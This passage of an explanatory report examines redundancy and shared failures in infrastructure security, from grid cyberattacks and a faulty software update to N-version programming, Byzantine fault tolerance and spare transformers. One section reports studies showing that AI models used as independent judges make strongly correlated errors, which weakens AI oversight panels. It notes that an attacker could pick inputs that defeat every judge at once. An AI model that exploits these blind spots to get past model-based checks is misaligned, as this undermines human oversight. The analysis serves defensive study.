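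The 52.7% figure depends on the assumption that governments do not share what they intercept. If two governments did, they would count as one colour, and the figure could fall but not rise. The calculation also gives each network only one colour. A real network has a country, an owner, and equipment from several makers, and would have to pass the test for each. *Bond and site color-avoiding percolation in scale free networks* (Kadović, Krause and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to links that share a vulnerability and added random failures. The test can also guide purchases. According to *Color-avoiding percolation* (2016), adding links or changing some nodes of the most common colour to another colour can raise a network's score.

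### Attacks on power companies in Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the attacks began within 30 minutes of each other. The companies believed the attackers had obtained legitimate logins beforehand. The US government attributes the campaign to Russian state actors.

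The three companies managed their grids with three different systems, but the attackers appear to have had access for more than six months and learned to operate all three. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, counts at least 27 disconnected substations. The companies shared a weakness outside the grid software. Someone with a stolen login could reach the controls remotely, apparently without a second proof of identity.

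The attackers also targeted the means of recovery. They scheduled backup power supplies for servers to disconnect, which at at least one company was meant to cut power to its own buildings or computer rooms during the blackout. The batteries still worked, but the attackers could control them over the same network that staff used to manage them. Thousands of calls flooded one company's call centre, so customers could not report outages or find out what was happening. The attackers also disabled communication equipment at substations, so staff could not close the breakers again from the control room.

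The companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. Technicians can operate a breaker by hand without the network, so this fallback did not share the weakness of the others. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because few of the country's customers lost power, and only briefly. They suggest letting each operator's workstation control only part of the grid, so that an attacker who captures the one for the eastern breakers cannot open the western ones. CISA's account rests mainly on interviews because the investigators could not independently review the technical evidence, but the interviews and documents supported one another.

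In Poland on 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snow, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more small wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, investigated and reported in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that every affected farm had the same kind of remote-access gateway, open to the Internet and with no second login step. Much of the equipment behind the gateways still had its default password. CERT Polska adds that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords at several sites, so a single stolen login could have opened many of them.

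The damaged equipment came from several manufacturers, but default passwords made all of it easy to enter. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* quotes US agencies' warning that this weakness is "not limited to specific vendors". Some sites had changed the administrator password on their control computers. The attackers tried to break it, failed, and left those computers undamaged.

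In the cost model, m was probably low because the attackers had automated at least part of the work at each farm. Changing a computer's password raised m for that computer without adding spare equipment. A typical farm also has a backup communication link to the grid operator, but the attackers damaged the controller that sends and receives the signals, so the backup link could not restore contact.

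The farms kept generating electricity, but grid operators could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska judged that the attackers could have disrupted generation too, but that losing all the affected farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Redundancy in the rest of the grid would therefore have been enough to withstand an attack of this size. Whether it would be enough for a larger one depends on how many other farms have the same weakness, since the attackers could add each of them with little extra effort.

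On the same day, the attackers tried to erase data across a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. Security software on the plant's computers detected and blocked the attempt. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant that December. The attackers used a route that investigators had not seen before, which involved a private mobile-data network.

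### A faulty update

The kind of security software that protected the Polish plant needs deep access to every computer it guards, so it can crash them all. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike released an update to its Falcon software for Windows, relying on tests from March. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes such updates as part of regular operations. When computers loaded the new file, it triggered a memory error that crashed Windows.

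CrowdStrike's update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. About 8.5 million devices crashed. Microsoft put this at less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Hospitals and airlines still suffered major disruption, presumably because many large organisations had bought the same product. Television stations went off air and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online after five days and about 99% after ten.

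A hospital with a main server and a backup server, both running Falcon on Windows, could have lost both within minutes. A second hospital meant to take its patients could have had the same problem. Because the update was an accident, it was a common-cause failure, and it does not show how much effort an attacker would need to take over such an update. That effort, s in the model, may be very high. But the incident shows that m can be close to zero, since CrowdStrike crashed the computers without doing anything at each one. Repairing them took much longer than sending the update, and CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, which an attacker would not have done.

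### When more guards give less security

People can also serve as spare components. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US nuclear facilities added guards, and many experts called for more. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards could make facilities less secure, because one error could defeat every guard at once, guards might rely on one another, and people who feel safer might take more risks.

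His comparison for the shared errors, which Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, retells, is an aircraft. A second engine helps if the first one stops, but a fire in either engine can destroy the whole aircraft. Suppose that each engine stops with probability p = 1% and catches fire with probability q = 0.01%, that one working engine is enough, and that any fire is fatal. The chance of losing the aircraft is then roughly

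p^n + nq

This is about 101 in 10,000 with one engine and 3 in 10,000 with two. A third engine doesn't improve it, and a fourth raises it to 4 in 10,000.

Among guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider who helps the attackers. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being such an insider, the chance of at least one among ten guards is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. With twenty guards, it is 18%. The guards work like parallel pumps against outsiders, but if a single insider can open the gate, every guard must be loyal. An attacker seeking an insider can also approach the guard most likely to accept, and a larger force includes more candidates.

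Guards sometimes steal what they protect. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with the nuclear-security researcher Matthew Bunn, reports that guards were responsible for 41% of the insider thefts in one database of thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. Guards therefore can't be ruled out as suspects, but we would need to know how many guards there were to estimate how likely any one of them is to steal.

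Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which each guard makes less effort because others are there to do the job. Psychologists have documented the same tendency among bystanders in an emergency. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's numerical example, in which one guard alone is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, the whole force has effectiveness 1 − (1 − e)^n.

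Bunn replied that the result depends on how effectiveness is assumed to decline as guards are added. He multiplied instead of subtracting, so that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness to 85%, or to 95%, of what it was. The table gives the whole force's effectiveness under each assumption.

| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
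| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | nearly 100% |

By Sagan's numbers, a third guard does slight harm and six guards are useless. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, because many facilities have large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that effectiveness drops to zero after a handful of guards. He notes that nobody has published data on how strong the effect is.

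Each guard could even become more effective in a larger force. Guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn expects guards to be more likely to stay and fight if their force is large enough to win. But he also adds to Sagan's list of dangers, warning that an operator in a hurry may make existing guards work longer hours, shorten background checks and training, or hold down pay. Interviews suggested that all of this had happened at some US plants after 2001.

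The third mechanism is riskier behaviour, which Sagan calls overcompensation. For example, a manager who has just doubled the guard force might put off repairing the fence. Ghaffarzadegan tested all three mechanisms in a computer simulation in which administrators keep hiring until people feel safe enough. Security rose at first, then fell because of insiders, and shirking made the fall worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a fall, but it left the facility more exposed to insiders. The simulation does not measure how likely any of this is at a real plant. The harm from insiders also depends on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, so an operator who expands both might avoid much of that harm.

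Other critics questioned the comparison with engineering. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Yellman thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubted that an extra guard is a redundant component at all, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. Bunn argued that a guard force that always beats three attackers may lose to ten, so more guards can be worthwhile even if they add nothing against three. He proposed using exercises with mock attackers to measure how performance changes with the size of the force. Such data were still scarce years later. At a panel hosted by CISAC (2017), Stanford's centre for international security, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn made them both realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

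A larger force also reduces the harm that one insider can do. In Bunn's example, three outsiders attack five guards, one of whom is on their side, so the fight is four against four. With twenty guards, it would be nineteen against four. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone where one person could cause a disaster. If each of ten guards has a 1% chance of being an insider, the probability that at least two are insiders is 0.4%, compared with 9.6% for at least one. These figures assume that guards turn independently, and an insider who recruits a colleague can defeat the rule.

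## Whether different designs and voting restore the protection

An operator whose pumps share a flaw can replace some of them with pumps of another design, so that one flaw does not affect them all. Engineers call this diversity. They often combine it with voting, in which several copies do the same job and the system acts on the majority answer. How much protection diversity and voting restore depends on how often different designs fail on the same occasion. The best-known measurements of this come from software.

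### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is the classic remedy for a bug that every copy of a program shares. Several teams separately write versions from the same specification, all versions run on the same input, and a voter picks the majority answer. Calculations of the benefit assume that the versions fail independently, as the calculations for spare pumps do.

Knight and Leveson reported a test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to enter the experiment. The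 researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on every one of those inputs too.

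Many of the programmers had made the same mistakes. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

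The published counts also show how much using different versions helped. The table gives averages over all possible pairs and trios of the 27 programs.

| Event | Measured, per million cases | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| A single program fails | 702 | 702 |
| Both of two programs fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two of three programs fail | 37 | 1.1 |

A majority vote among three programs would therefore have failed about 19 times less often than an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed more than 600 times less often. Knight and Leveson wrote that N-version programming may still work, but less reliably than the theory predicts, and that a system might need more versions to compensate. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that such systems can bring useful gains in practice even without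 independence.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Students wrote the programs, which were only 327 to 1,004 lines long and all solved the same problem, so the result doesn't give a general rate of joint failure. It does mean that nobody can simply assume that versions fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. If two versions should fail together no more than once in a billion hours, testing them on a single computer would take more than 100,000 years, on average, to produce one joint failure.

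Some operators use different programs only to detect disagreement, without determining which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagree, the signals turn red. The system fails dangerously only if both programs make the same mistake at the same time.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

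Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 how teams that never communicate can still fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. For any given input, two teams fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(one program fails) = mean of θ

P(both programs fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

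The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the joint failure rate exceeds the product of the separate rates.

Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, half of all teams get each one wrong, and every team gets the rest right. Each program fails 1% of the time, like the pumps at the waterworks. Two programs fail together on 2% × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5% of inputs, which is 50 times the 0.01% that independence predicts. Each further version halves the risk that they all fail together, whereas an independent pump would divide it by 100.

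Knight and Leveson's students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they found hardest, which fits this explanation. Testing may add to the effect. A compiler or an ordinary test may catch one person's slip more easily than a misconception that many people share, so the shared faults remain.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method gets its own θ:

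P(both programs fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, suppose method B also has trouble with 2% of inputs, but a different 2%. The two programs then never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

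This is an argument for choosing the differences on purpose. Two teams writing software to read a pressure gauge will probably struggle with the same odd readings, while a program that relies on a flow meter may not. The theory does not provide a way to find methods with a negative covariance. Versions that look different can still fail together, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separately measures how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs.

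### An attacker can look for the worst input

Both formulas average over inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker who knows which inputs are hard can pick the worst one, so the probability that both versions fail becomes

max over x of [ θA(x) × θB(x) ]

Two programs that fail together on one input in a million give excellent protection against chance, but an attacker who finds that input can defeat both every time. A negative covariance doesn't prevent this, because it describes the average, and a few inputs can still defeat both methods. In the 1986 experiment, anyone with copies of the programs could have run the same kind of random tests and found the two inputs that defeated eight of them.

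Diversity still helps by making such inputs rarer, so the attacker has to search longer. How long the search takes depends partly on luck, and Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Redundancy and diversity in security* (2004) that probability is therefore a suitable tool even when the threat is intentional. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (2016), Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini report that they often hear the objection that nobody can put a probability on deliberate human action. They answer that probabilities are a way to reason about uncertainty, not to remove it.

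In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia and colleagues used 18 years of data from a public vulnerability database to count the flaws that 11 operating systems shared. Several combinations had few flaws in common, so an operator who chooses the systems carefully can avoid most of the known shared flaws. But the database lists only reported flaws, and an attacker may know of others.

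Copies can also share more than an operating system. Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna (2022), in *Redundancy-Based Intrusion Tolerance Approaches Moving from Classical Fault Tolerance Methods*, include a common site and common security rules, and using different operating systems removes neither. Similarly, the Polish wind and solar farms bought from several manufacturers but were still vulnerable because of default passwords.

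### What it costs to break several designs

The earlier cost model, with 10 to disable a single pump, 30 to find a shared flaw and 1 per pump to use it, can also show what diversity is worth. Suppose the pumps belong to design families. Pumps in the same family share their flaws, and each family needs a flaw of its own:

attack cost = sum over all families of the smaller of [ 10 × pumps in the family ] and [ 30 + pumps in the family ]

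Stopping five pumps from five different families costs the attacker 50, compared with 35 for five identical pumps. Each pump again adds its full 10 to the total, because no attacker would spend 30 to find a flaw that stops only one pump.

The operator doesn't need a new design for every pump. For ten pumps, the costs are as follows.

| Design families | Pumps in each family | Cost of stopping all ten |
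|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 70 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 94 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 in each | 100 |

A flaw is useful to an attacker only if it stops at least four pumps, so four designs protect the waterworks as well as ten would, and they cost less.

The benefit shrinks if everyone buys the same set of designs. Suppose 100 waterworks each have five pumps, one from each of the same five families. An attacker who stops all 500 pumps pays 150 for the five flaws and 500 to use them, or 6.5 per waterworks. If all the pumps were identical, the attack would cost 5.3 per waterworks, so the diversity adds very little to the attacker's cost. It would add more if the waterworks bought from different sets of suppliers.

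### Control against secrecy

An attacker who wants to stop the water has to break every design, but one who wants to steal a secret held by every copy has to break only one. Gashi and colleagues, at City University London, analyzed this difference in an industrial motor controller. Three sensors measure the motor's position and send encrypted readings over three cables, and a voter passes on the majority reading. An attacker who taps the cables can read the data after breaking the encryption of just one channel. Forging a majority of the readings requires compromising two channels, but it could cause an accident.

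Their analysis starts with the encryption keys. Suppose a weakness in how the maker generated the keys makes it possible to search for them by trial and error, and let τ be the share of possible keys that the attacker can afford to try. If all three channels use one key, the attacker finds it with probability τ and can then both read and forge everything. If each channel has its own key, the attacker does best to work on one channel until its key turns up and then start on the next. The chance of finding two keys is then

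P(two keys) ≈ τ²/2

An attacker who can try 20% of the keys has a 20% chance of taking control of the motor if the channels share a key, but only a 2% chance if each has its own. Raising that to 20% would take the equivalent of trying 63% of the keys, about three times as many. The chance of reading one channel is 20% either way, so different keys make the motor harder to take over without weakening secrecy. They help much less against an attacker who can search every possible key, because finding both keys for certain takes only twice the work of finding one.

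Different keys are useless if the encryption product itself has a serious flaw, perhaps one that a corrupt supplier put there. The designer can then buy different products for the three channels. Suppose several products on the market look equally good, but some have a fatal flaw known only to the attacker, and the designer picks among them at random. The formulas from Gashi and colleagues give these probabilities.

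| Products used | Secrets exposed, 1 of 5 flawed | Control exposed, 1 of 5 flawed | Secrets exposed, 3 of 7 flawed | Control exposed, 3 of 7 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in all channels | 20% | 20% | 43% | 43% |
| Two | 40% | 20% | 71% | 43% |
| Three | 60% | 0% | 89% | 37% |

Using two products is a bad compromise, because one of them has to serve two channels and a flaw in it still gives the attacker a majority. Using three makes forgery impossible if only one of the seven products on the market has the flaw, but it triples the chance of a leak. In that case, three products are worth using if a hijacked motor would cost more than twice as much as a leak. If three of the seven have flaws, a hijacking must cost more than eight times as much as a leak to justify using three products, and if half of all products do, diversity no longer helps. Gashi and colleagues judge that diversity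 is usually the right choice where sabotage is the main concern, since a hijacking can lead directly to a costly accident.

In some plants, any one of several safety devices can shut down the process. An attacker has to break all of them to prevent a necessary shutdown, but only one to cause a needless shutdown. A designer therefore has to decide which failure is worse before choosing how many devices must agree.

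### Copies that lie to one another

A voter is itself a component, and an attacker who captures it doesn't need to capture any of the copies. The copies can avoid this single point of failure by exchanging answers and deciding among themselves. But a captured copy may tell one neighbour to open a valve and another to keep it closed. Computer scientists call such arbitrary, possibly deceitful behaviour a Byzantine fault. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A system has Byzantine fault tolerance if its honest members still agree.

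Three generals cannot manage this if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to lieutenants A and B, who then tell each other what they received. A has an order to attack, but B reports an order to retreat. Two explanations fit:

- B is the traitor and is lying about the order. A must obey the loyal commander and attack.
- The commander is the traitor and sent the two lieutenants different orders. B is telling the truth.

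A cannot tell which explanation is true, so A has to attack in both cases. If the commander is the traitor, B has an order to retreat, hears from A about an order to attack, and by the same reasoning has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things. Sending more messages doesn't help, because the traitor can keep lying in a way that fits both explanations.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem if only one general is a traitor. The three lieutenants tell each other what the commander ordered, and each follows the majority of the three orders. If a lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true orders, one from the commander and one from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same decision. Unforgeable signatures would also solve the problem with three generals,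 because a lieutenant could not invent an order from the commander.

On a computer network, a silent copy may be captured or merely slow, and the others can't tell which. This leads to a general rule for a system of n copies that has to survive f captured ones:

1. The system can wait for at most n − f answers, because the captured copies may never reply.
2. Two decisions may therefore rest on two different groups of n − f copies. Any two such groups have at least n − 2f members in common.
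3. At least one common member must be honest. Otherwise the captured copies could support one decision in one group and the opposite decision in the other.
4. So n − 2f must be greater than f, which means that n must be at least 3f + 1.

With four copies, one of them captured, each decision needs three copies to agree. Any two groups of three share at least two copies, so at least one shared copy is honest. With three copies, two groups of two may share only one, which could be the captured one. Signatures don't remove this requirement, because a captured copy can sign two contradictory messages and a slow network can keep the others from comparing them in time. A system with a trusted voter needs only 2f + 1 copies to tolerate f captured ones.

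The limit of f captured copies applies to the whole life of the system, so an attacker who takes one copy a year will eventually exceed it. Castro and Liskov addressed this in *Practical Byzantine fault tolerance and proactive recovery* (2002). Their system restarts each copy from clean software on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects an attack, so the attacker has to capture more than f copies between recoveries. If an attacker captures one of four copies every ten days and there is no recovery, the attacker has two copies on day 20, which exceeds the limit of one. If the system cleans every copy weekly, the attacker loses the first copy before capturing the second. But the clean software still contains the original flaw, so an attacker who can exploit it within minutes can capture every copy between two recoveries.

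The proof assumes that the attacker captures at most f copies. It doesn't show that the attacker can't capture more. If all copies run the same software, an attacker can use one flaw to capture all of them and make the system agree on whatever the attacker wants. Adding more copies helps little. A system needs 31 copies to survive the capture of ten. At the earlier costs, capturing 11 of them would cost 110 one by one, but 41 through a shared flaw.

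To survive any one flaw, the system must have no more than f copies in each design family. Three families of f copies make 3f, one short of the required 3f + 1, so the system needs at least four different designs. Ten copies that must survive three captures could be split 3, 3, 2 and 2. An operator with only three suitable operating systems cannot meet this condition, however many copies it runs.

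### AI models as independent checkers

Developers increasingly use large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, to check answers, code and the work of other models. Some take a majority vote among models from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes. The 1986 experiment gave researchers reason to test whether they do, and researchers have now done so.

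Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Individually, the models were right on 64 to 72% of the pairs. Their majority vote was right on 72.0%, practically the same as the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation where votes were independent and some pairs were harder than others, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

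A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with this correlation cannot raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Spare pumps with a common cause of failure have a similar limit of 1/β.

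Choosing models from different companies made little difference. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers, and a panel of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so an answer marked wrong may only be a minority opinion, but the panel was still worth only 1.99 votes on a different task with definite right answers. By the same formula, panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, although this estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable.

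Other tasks show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

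*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.83 among 15 small models that estimated quantities, though this falls to between 0.64 and 0.67 with measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were also correlated with those of models built specifically for judging.

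### Whether stronger models err more alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models using answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair, they took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Excluding the other questions avoids calling two good models similar just because both are usually right.

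On the first leaderboard, pairs of models agreed on 42% of these questions, compared with about 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they agreed on 60%, compared with 33% expected at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. On the second leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the more accurate models again made more similar errors.

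Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a finer measure. It uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options would agree by chance on about 65% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose clearly with accuracy.

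Question difficulty could explain both findings. Stronger models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with one very tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the trend. The cause matters less to someone relying on a panel, because a tempting wrong answer defeats the vote just as well as a flaw in the training data does.

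Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, but *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) includes a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used a small, older model to score how hard each question was, and checked whether other models failed on the questions with high scores. When a question GPT-6 Astra got wrong was compared with one it got right, the wrong one had the higher score about 85% of the time. This is weak evidence because the model made only six errors, but it fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which some inputs are hard for everyone. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so a panel of them can be more reliable overall even if a larger share of its mistakes are common to all members.

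Similar errors also distort the grades models give one another. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge. In tests by Goel and colleagues with nine judges and 39 other models, judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

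A panel is more useful if disagreement raises an alarm, as it does on the Gothenburg railway. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and wrong on about 29 of these. An operator who accepted only unanimous answers would let through about 29 errors, compared with 282 from the best single judge, but people would have to check the other 681 pairs. An attacker who could choose what the panel sees would look for more cases like those 29, where no alarm is raised because all nine judges give the same wrong answer.

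## How spares and repair work when attacks repeat

Different designs and voting protect a system only while enough copies still work. After an attack, the operator has to replace the lost equipment, and an attacker who remains free can strike again before crews finish.

A waterworks can install its third pump next to the other two or keep it in a warehouse. The installed pump takes over within seconds, but an attacker who gets into the pump room can disable it along with the others. The stored pump can't help during the attack but shortens the outage afterwards, and an attacker who wants to prevent that has to find the warehouse. N-1 planning and the formula p^n count only installed capacity. The value of stored spares depends on how many there are, where they are and how fast crews can install them.

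### Why ordinary stocks run out

Large transformers are among the hardest parts of a power grid to replace. High-voltage units make up less than 3% of the transformers in US substations but carry at least 60% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service. One 345 kV unit weighs 435 tons with its cooling oil. Manufacturers design most high-voltage units for one place in the grid, and the design alone can take three to four months.

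Utilities do keep spares. Salmeron and Wood (2015), in *The Value of Recovery Transformers in Protecting an Electric Transmission Grid*, give three reasons why these could fail to protect against an attack:

- The stocks are small, because large transformers are expensive and seldom fail by chance.
- The spares often stand beside the working transformers, so an attack on the substation would probably destroy both.
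- New transformers take so long to arrive that losing several at once could mean months of poor service.

These habits make sense against random faults. Suppose a utility has 100 large transformers, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a replacement takes two years to arrive. On average, one fails each year and two are on order. If failures are independent, more than five are on order less than 2% of the time, so five spares are nearly always enough. An attacker who destroys one transformer every ten days uses up the five spares in 50 days, almost two years before the first replacement arrives.

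Utilities can save money by sharing spare transformers. In the example, ten such utilities could get the same protection from about 30 shared spares as from 50 separate ones, because their transformers seldom fail at the same time. An attacker can make them fail together, so the size of the shared stock should depend on the attack it has to cover as well as on the failure rate. US utilities can share the cost of spares through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which may require members to buy some.

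### What a few fast spares can do

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended stockpiling large transformers that crews can move easily. The Department of Homeland Security had by then paid for a prototype that travels by truck and replaces a common type, which converts 345 kV to 138 kV. Salmeron and Wood call such units recovery spares and added them to an attacker-defender model. The operator in their model also decides which destroyed transformer each spare should replace. For every transformer type t, the choice must satisfy

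spares of type t installed ≤ spares of type t in stock

Any other destroyed transformer has to wait for a new one. The attacker, as usual in such models, knows the stock.

They tested the model on a regional US grid with more than 500 substations, stocked recovery spares for three types of transformer, and let the attacker destroy five substations. To keep the calculation manageable, they limited the attacker to 74 promising targets in the hardest test, which still left more than 16 million combinations. A small stock of spares cut unserved demand considerably. Having more than four spares gave the operator no further benefit, even though a worst-case attack could disable far more than four transformers.

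A smaller test grid, with ten transformers in four substations, shows two ways this can happen. With one attack budget, the attacker struck substations when there were fewer than four spares. Once there were four, the attacker switched to individual buses, the points where lines and generators connect, which a spare transformer can't replace. With another budget, the attacker kept striking two substations, even though four spares limited the damage to the time before they arrived. Each of those substations needed only two of its four transformers to work fully, so four spares restored both and a fifth would not have helped.

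The number four is not a safe guide for a real stockpile. Salmeron and Wood assumed that crews would repair or replace everything within 30 days, and that a transformer with a spare would be back after 10 days, so a spare saved at most 20 days. If a new transformer takes two years, each one without a spare is out of service for far longer, and an attacker has more reason to choose types that the stock doesn't cover. Salmeron and Wood found no simple rule for the right number of spares and warned that other grids might be less robust. In their model, the attacker also strikes only once and never targets the spares.

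### Attack rate times repair time

If the attacks continue, the number of units out of service settles at an average of

average units out = attack rate × repair time

If every repair takes 32 days, the units out of service today are those lost in the past 32 days. At one loss every ten days, an average of 3.2 units are out. The table uses this attack rate throughout.

| How the operator replaces a lost unit | Time needed | Average units out |
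|---|---|---|
| Fast spare | 5 days | 0.5 |
| Repair, at the 768 hours assumed in the 2004 grid model | 32 days | 3.2 |
| New unit, 50-week order | 350 days | 35 |
| New unit, two-year order | 730 days | 73 |
| New unit, 128-week order | 896 days | 90 |
| New unit, four-year order | 1,461 days | 146 |

The attack rate and the five-day figure are invented, but the comparison holds for any attack rate. With a two-year order time, the shortage grows gradually, from ten units out after 100 days to 73 after two years, so an operator who looks only at the first few months could badly underestimate how large it will become.

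Fast spares keep the average at 0.5 only while the stock lasts. If new units take two years to arrive, the attacker destroys 73 before the first one comes, so the operator needs about 73 spares to replace each loss in five days. A stock of ten lasts 100 days, after which even excellent repair crews have to wait for new units.

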